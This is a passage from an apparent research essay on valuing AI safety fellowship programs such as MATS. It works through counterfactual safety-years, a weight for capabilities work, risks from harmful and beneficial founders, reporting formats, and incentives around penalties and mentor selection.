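A startup of 35 people probably can't do that. Even if each of them contributed 50 times as much as the average capabilities researcher, a year of their work would bring advanced AI forward by about 25 days. At 5,000 safety-years per year of delay, that is equivalent to losing 35 safety careers, so the company would need about 11 years to reach 395. A new frontier lab could reach that number much faster. One participant in the founders discussion similarly argued that most safety startups would find it hard to do much harm when the whole economy is already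 pushing AI forward. They named two exceptions, a new frontier company, perhaps the size of the French developer Mistral, and a "toxic" advocacy group. They wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras might be exceptions too.

Smaller companies can still matter. If each of the 100 alumni has a 1 in 500 chance of founding a company that does enough harm to cancel out 35 careers, the expected deduction is 7 careers, compared with 1 for the ten ordinary capabilities careers combined.

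The odds are as uncertain as the harm:

| Chance that an alumnus founds a harmful company | Expected companies per 100 alumni | Break-even harm, in safety careers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 79 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 395 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 | 1,580 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 7,900 |

A program's own record won't narrow down the odds much. If each alum has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a harmful founder, a cohort of 100 has an 82% chance of producing none, and a program with 446 alumni, the size of MATS at the start of 2026, still has a 41% chance. If an evaluator checked all 446 and found none, the true odds could still be as high as about 1 in 150 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The break-even harm would then be about 120 careers. Pooling the records of many programs would help, as long as the evaluator counts each founder only once.

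### Counting good founders by the same rule

The calculation so far is unfair to the program, because alumni also found organizations that do a lot of good. Suppose each alumnus has the same 1 in 500 chance of founding one, worth *B* safety careers. The net value is now

79 + 0.2*B* − 0.2*H*,

and the break-even harm rises from 395 to 395 + *B*. If *B* and *H* are both 1,000, the result depends on which founders the evaluator includes:

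| Founders included | Net value, in safety careers |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Only harmful founders | −121 |
| Only beneficial founders | 279 |
| Both | 79 |

A critic who brings up the labs but ignores the safety organizations is using the second row. A program that lists only its best founder on its website is using the third. The fourth row gives the same answer as the first, but only because it assumes that harmful and beneficial founders are equally likely and have equally large effects. If harmful founders were half as common as beneficial ones, the net value would be 179.

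The match also hides a large difference in risk. With both kinds of founder included, the standard deviation is about 630 careers, so a single cohort's result could easily be hundreds of careers above or below 79. One reply to Kidd argued that AI safety founders should therefore be more cautious than ordinary entrepreneurs. An investor in a failed startup loses at most their investment, whereas a donor trying to reduce risk can end up increasing it.

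Equal attribution also means using the same standard of causation. Marius Hobbhahn's account of founding Apollo shows why this is difficult. Hobbhahn credited MATS with providing time to develop a research agenda and find the first team members, but also credited earlier personal grants, encouragement from a MATS mentor and others in the Bay Area, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. Several of these may have been essential.

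If MATS asks what would have happened without MATS, it can claim all of Apollo's value, and so can every other supporter whose help was essential. Each claim may be correct, but a donor who adds them up will count Apollo several times. The evaluator can instead divide the credit, and either method works if it is also used for harmful companies. Suppose one company does as much good as 300 safety careers, another does as much harm as 300 do good, and each needed all three of its supporters to get started. A program that supported both has a total of zero if it uses either method consistently, but it could reach +200 by claiming all of the credit for the first and only a third of the blame for the second.

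The same goes for replaceability. If an evaluator discounts the harm of Mechanize because Deeptune and Bespoke Labs sell similar products, they should also ask who else would have started Apollo. The answers may differ, which would be a good reason to treat the founders differently. According to the summary in Bergal's post, Hobbhahn had concluded that nobody was building tests for models that deceive their developers, so Apollo may have been much harder to replace at the time.

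To treat good and bad outcomes consistently, the evaluator should list every organization alumni have founded before deciding which ones did good, then ask the same questions about each: what the program changed, who else would have founded it, and over what period to count the effects. Some founders will count as both a benefit and a harm. Sam Bankman-Fried is one, since 7 of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey listed FTX's charitable fund among the four main influences on their careers.

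For other companies, people disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative. Habryka cites Anthropic as a warning about founders, while Carlsmith thinks it does more good than harm. An evaluator who gives a company like this a 60% chance of subtracting 1,000 safety careers and a 40% chance of adding 1,000 should enter −200, and show how the total would change if either side were right.

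## Calculating, reporting and using a net figure

Suppose a fellowship spends $5 million on 100 people. Two years later, a funder wants to know what the program achieved through one year of their work. The evaluator starts with a list of everyone who entered the program, finds out what each person did that year, and sorts the jobs by role.

| Work during the year | Alumni | Safety-years | Capabilities-years |
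|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside the labs | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Safety team at a frontier lab | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed role at a lab, split half and half | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Pretraining or product role at a lab | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Startup selling training environments | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated job, no job or unknown | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 10 |

To estimate what the alumni would have done without the program, the evaluator looks up 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. They did 30 years of safety work and 4 of capabilities work. The program therefore added 50 safety-years and 6 capabilities-years, and its net value is

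(80 − 30) − *w* × (10 − 4) = 50 − 6*w*.

| Capabilities weight (*w*) | Net safety-years | Net safety-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8.3 (break-even) | 0 | 0 |

A *w* of 0.1 is within the range that MATS and Kidd have suggested, while 8 is 40 times the top of that range.

At a *w* of 0.1, each net safety-year costs about $101,000, excluding the alumni's salaries, which their employers pay. This figure covers only the first year. If both groups kept the same jobs for three years, the cost would fall to about $34,000, but some of the rejected applicants will probably get into safety work later, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The evaluator should therefore follow both groups instead of multiplying the first year's result by the length of a career.

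The calculation also assumes that nobody is replaceable. If both kinds of job are 75% replaceable, the program produces only 2.5 net safety-years per $1 million at a *w* of 0.1, but its break-even weight stays at 8.3.

Now suppose that 15 of the alumni, not 4, would have done capabilities work without the program. Ten of them do it now, so the program has removed five capabilities-years:

50 − *w* × (10 − 15) = 50 + 5*w*.

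At a *w* of 0.1, the value rises from 49.4 to 50.5, or 10.1 per $1 million. At a *w* of 8, it rises from 2 to 90, although the alumni have the same jobs as before.

Fifteen is a plausible number for a technical fellowship. When MATS asked one summer cohort what they might have done otherwise, 41% chose working at a tech company (they could give several answers). If 41 of the 100 alumni in the example would have gone to tech companies, a little over a third of them would have had to work on capabilities to reach 15.

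### Choosing a format

| Purpose | Format | The example in that format |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking programs | One net number | 9.9 safety-years per $1 million at a *w* of 0.1 |
| Public reporting | Separate lines and a break-even weight | 50 safety-years and 6 capabilities-years added for $5 million; break-even *w* of 8.3 |
| Deciding whether to fund at all | Full distribution | 96% chance of about 49 to 51 safety-years, 2.5% chance of 2, 1.25% chance of −46 |

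One number per program makes it easy for a funder to rank twenty applications. The Center for AI Safety used this format in its 2023 models. The ranking is fair only if the evaluator uses the same *w*, job categories and method of estimating the counterfactual for every program.

The ranking of programs can also depend on *w*. Suppose a policy fellowship also costs $5 million and adds 45 safety-years and one capabilities-year. At a *w* of 0.1, the research fellowship is ahead by 49.4 to 44.9. At a *w* of 8, the policy fellowship is ahead by 37 to 2. They are equal at a *w* of 1, so a funder who is confident that *w* is well below 1 can rely on a single net figure. Anyone else should rank the programs at two or three weights and see which ones change position.

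Separate lines are better for the public because readers disagree about *w* and can't apply their own value if the evaluator has already subtracted the harm. The report should also list safety jobs at frontier labs separately, since some readers would assign those 20 alumni no value or negative value. The break-even weight is a useful summary, but as a ratio it doesn't show how much a program achieved. A program that added 5 safety-years and 0.6 capabilities-years for the same $5 million would also break even at 8.3.

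MATS's public figures don't yet follow this format. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives the share of alumni in safety work and says around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, but readers have to work out the capabilities share from the 8:1 ratio in a forum comment. If MATS also reported the share in capabilities jobs and what near-miss applicants are doing, readers could calculate a net value.

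The decision whether to fund a program at all depends on unlikely outcomes that a single average doesn't show. The distribution in the table uses the probabilities from the earlier example, with a 65% chance that *w* is 0.1, a 30% chance that it is −0.1 and a 5% chance that it is 8. It also includes uncertainty about the number of capabilities-years added. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that number runs from about −1 to 13, so the evaluator gives a 50% chance to 6 and a 25% chance each to 0 and 12. The program does net harm only if it added 12 capabilities-years and *w* is 8, which has a probability of 1 in 80. The mean of the distribution is 47.4 safety-years.

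For a funder whose *w* is close to 0.1, the 95% interval on the safety line runs from about 38 to 62 safety-years, and that margin of 12 either way is 20 times the deduction of 0.6. Following up more rejected applicants would therefore improve the estimate more than arguing further about *w*.

The funder also has to compare the program with other uses of the money. If other grants produce 8 safety-years per $1 million, $5 million spent elsewhere would produce 40. The program does better only if 50 − 6*w* is more than 40, so *w* must be below about 1.7. A break-even weight of 8.3 therefore makes the case for funding look safer than it is.

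The distribution should also include founders, both those who do good and those who do harm. After the summer 2023 program, someone at MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars were responsible for most of the impact. If so, few scholars have an impact near the average, and most of the uncertainty is about a handful of people. Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that funders should judge each intervention by its effect on a specific group of people, and that someone can be skeptical of some programs and excited about others. A separate distribution for each program lets funders do this, provided that the evaluator doesn't assume the same odds of a harmful founder for every program.

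### Errors a reviewer should look for

A reviewer should first ask the evaluator for four numbers: safety-years and capabilities-years, each with and without the program. The figure is net only if the evaluator can supply all four.

| Error | How to spot it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a gross count net | No estimate of what alumni would have done otherwise | 79 safety-years instead of 49.4 at a *w* of 0.1 |
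| Treating "works at a lab" as one category | Employers but no roles | Alumni do 2 or 34 capabilities-years, depending on the label, instead of 10 |
| Counting harm without its counterfactual | Safety-years are net, but capabilities-years are a head count | −30 instead of 2 at a *w* of 8 |
| Assuming non-respondents are like respondents | No response rate, or survey percentages applied to all alumni | Break-even weight of 8.3 when the true one may be 3.6 |
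| Applying a median worker's *w* to a founder | One weight for every capabilities alumnus | 49.4 instead of −0.5 |

Programs have a motive to make the first error, and critics the third. The third is harder to notice because half of the calculation is right. The evaluator works out that the program added 50 safety-years, but then subtracts *w* for all ten capabilities alumni, including the four who would have done that work anyway.

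For the fourth error, suppose half of the alumni answered a survey, with 40 respondents in safety work and 5 in capabilities work, and the evaluator doubled these counts to get the figures of 80 and 10. If the other half contains 30 people in safety and 10 in capabilities, the true totals are 70 and 15, and the program added 40 safety-years and 11 capabilities-years. A reviewer should also check how the evaluator handled late replies, since two of them tripled MATS's published share.

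For the fifth, suppose one of the six capabilities alumni the program added has founded a company that does 50 safety-years of harm during the year. At a *w* of 0.1, the other five do 0.5 safety-years of harm between them, so the total is 50 − 0.5 − 50 = −0.5. The reviewer should then check whether the evaluator has counted any founders among the 80 safety alumni as one safety-year each.

The Center for AI Safety warned that the numbers in its models "should not be taken out of context", but people will quote whatever number is easiest, so the evaluator should put *w* and the year in the same sentence as the result.

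### How a penalty could backfire

Programs depend on funders, so deducting for capabilities alumni gives programs a reason to report fewer of them. The easiest way to do that is to relabel roles. If the program in the example calls all eight mixed roles safety work, without any alumnus changing jobs, its totals become 84 safety-years and 6 capabilities-years, and it appears to have added 54 and 2. At a *w* of 1, its score rises from 44 to 52, and its break-even weight rises from 8.3 to 27.

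A reasonable definition of success can still let a program count too many of its capabilities alumni as successes. In 2023, MATS counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or acquired skills that could later get them an alignment job. Some of these alumni probably will be successes. But almost any engineering job at a frontier lab teaches skills that a safety team could use, so a program under pressure could put most of its capabilities alumni in this group.

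A program can also avoid the deduction by not publishing data on its alumni. MATS has released more about its capabilities alumni than other programs have. A funder who deducts only for reported capabilities alumni would penalize MATS for its openness and give a higher score to a program that never asked its alumni what work they do. One remedy is to assume an unfavorable number wherever data is missing. If the funder assumes 15 capabilities alumni per 100 unless a program shows otherwise, any program with fewer than 15 per 100 gains by publishing.

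It would be better for the funder to collect the data. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team ran similar career surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. A future survey could start from the participant lists of every program the team funds, so that it includes people who left the field, and could use one set of job categories throughout. Alumni may be more candid with an outside evaluator who promises not to share individual answers with the funder.

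A penalty on the gross number of capabilities alumni also rewards programs for admitting the people who need them least. For example, one applicant might have a 90% chance of doing safety work without the program and 95% with it, and no chance of ever working on capabilities. Another might have a 10% chance of doing safety work and a 50% chance of doing capabilities work without the program, but a 60% chance of safety work and a 30% chance of capabilities work with it. The penalty would count against admitting the second applicant, even though at a *w* of 0.1 that would add 0.52 safety-years a year, compared with 0.05 for the first. Funders who use a penalty should apply it to the capabilities-years a program adds.

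Even then, the penalty may not be worth it for a funder with a low *w*. At a *w* of 0.1, it takes 0.6 safety-years off a total of 50, or 1.2%, and the funder could easily lose more than that if the penalty makes programs report less honestly. Such a funder should require programs to report capabilities alumni but not cut grants because of the number. At a *w* of 1, the penalty is 12%, which could change which programs get money, so the funder should pay someone outside the programs to classify the jobs.

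### What programs can change

Programs can reduce the capabilities work they cause, but some ways of doing this also reduce their safety work. Suppose stricter admissions would avoid three of the six added capabilities-years but lose two safety-years. The net value would change from 50 − 6*w* to 48 − 3*w*, which is an improvement only if *w* is above two thirds. At a *w* of 0.1, avoiding three capabilities-years is worth 0.3 safety-years, so a measure that does this is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.3 safety-years.

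Programs can select for motivation with little effort. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference ranking. MATS found that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, and 3.8% of those whose scores were in the bottom fifth. Much of this difference was because low scorers rarely reached the stage where mentors rank people. Counting the kinds of earlier AI safety activity an applicant listed predicted who would be ranked barely better than chance, perhaps because the count doesn't distinguish superficial courses from serious ones.

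These results are about getting into MATS, and the cohort finished too recently to show whether high scorers stay in safety work. Applicants can also learn which ranking MATS prefers. An internal memo argued that MATS should filter more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. MATS should first check whether the scores predict what people do two years later.

Low pay is another filter, which MATS uses deliberately, though it pays more than comparable academic positions. Before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, based on feedback from alumni. The stipend was $5,000 a month for the autumn 2026 cohort and is $6,400 for the next one. Kidd estimates that a junior engineer at a frontier lab earns $350,000 a year, or about $29,000 a month.

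A gap that large should put off people who mainly want money now, but it won't deter someone who sees three months at MATS as a way to get a lab job afterwards. It may also exclude committed people with children or debts, although free housing and meals help. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety staff at the frontier labs earn the same as their colleagues, so alumni who want a high salary after the program can get one without moving to capabilities work.

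Programs can also help fellows find safety jobs quickly. When MATS interviewed employers and funders in late 2025, some asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as research judgment, speed and independence. They trust such evaluations from researchers they know, whereas "every professor says their students are brilliant". Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. For policy fellows, employers recommended placements in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks.

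Another recommendation was to let fellows practice on large shared codebases like those at the labs. This would help them get safety jobs, but would help them at least as much to get jobs on pretraining teams. A program could offer it mainly to fellows who already have a safety team in mind. The mentor evaluations could also help with either kind of job, so the program might send the evaluations directly to safety employers.

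Funding between jobs also matters. After the winter 2023–24 program, scholars told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles to a safety career were their publication record and funding. Suppose a program gives fellows who would otherwise join a pretraining team $30,000 each to support them while they look for safety work. If one in three then does a year of safety work instead of a year of capabilities work, each success costs $90,000 and is worth 1 + *w* net safety-years. If *w* is 0.1, that is about $82,000 per net safety-year, somewhat less than the program's average of $101,000.

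### Choosing mentors, and the pull of the labs

The choice of mentors may matter more than any of these measures, because mentors decide who gets in and what fellows learn. Kidd describes MATS's selection of fellows as something like a service to mentors, with tests designed around what each mentor wants.

MATS has plenty of mentors to choose from. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, when MATS expected to take 80. It chose among the mentors by asking experts with a range of views how valuable different research directions were. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It could give some preference to research that teaches fellows skills the labs' capabilities teams want less.

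Habryka thinks programs face the opposite pressure. In the late 2025 discussion of founders, he argued that the organizations with the most money want to hire machine-learning researchers, and that jobs at the labs are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. So a program that uses mentors' ratings and job placements to measure its success will, on his view, drift towards people with machine-learning skill, whether or not they care about the risks. He thought the typical MATS participant had become a worse contributor to the field over the last few cohorts, and said that half the participants couldn't really explain by the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk.

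Kidd disagreed about the participants, noting that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 and that measures of technical ability had consistently risen. Kidd agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, but saw this as "a feature, not a bug". The field had moved from theory to experiments, and many mentors think people can learn strategy on the job. Kidd also expected demand for strategic knowledge to recover as AI takes over more routine experimental work.

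Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying to MATS to pursue a lab career, so the falling rate doesn't settle the argument. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts had met people in the later one who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed that most participants were very concerned about it.

MATS's own data gives some support to each side. In its May 2026 analysis of how it selects fellows, MATS found that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four recent cohorts. That shows neither a steady rise nor a clear decline, although mentors looking for different things could give the same score. MATS also found that a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated fellows' work. MATS had therefore been giving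 weight to coding skill that, among the people it admitted, did not make for better fellows. This is the kind of drift Habryka describes, but it is easy to correct, and the analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The disagreement matters for a valuation because most career data comes from earlier cohorts. If newer fellows are less committed to safety, an evaluator who applies the earlier cohorts' capabilities share to them will underestimate the harm. In the example, if capabilities alumni rose from 10 to 15 while safety alumni stayed at 80 and the counterfactual at 4, the break-even weight would fall from 8.3 to 4.5.

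Repeat surveys could show whether this is happening, as long as MATS compares cohorts at the same point after the program. A follow-up like the one five months after the spring 2024 extension would miss later moves into pretraining. MATS could survey every cohort after two years and group the answers by research area rather than by mentor, since most mentors have only one or two fellows at a time. If the share of alumni doing capabilities work is rising, and is highest among those whose mentors chose them mainly for machine-learning skill, Habryka is probably right and MATS should give more of its places to other mentors.
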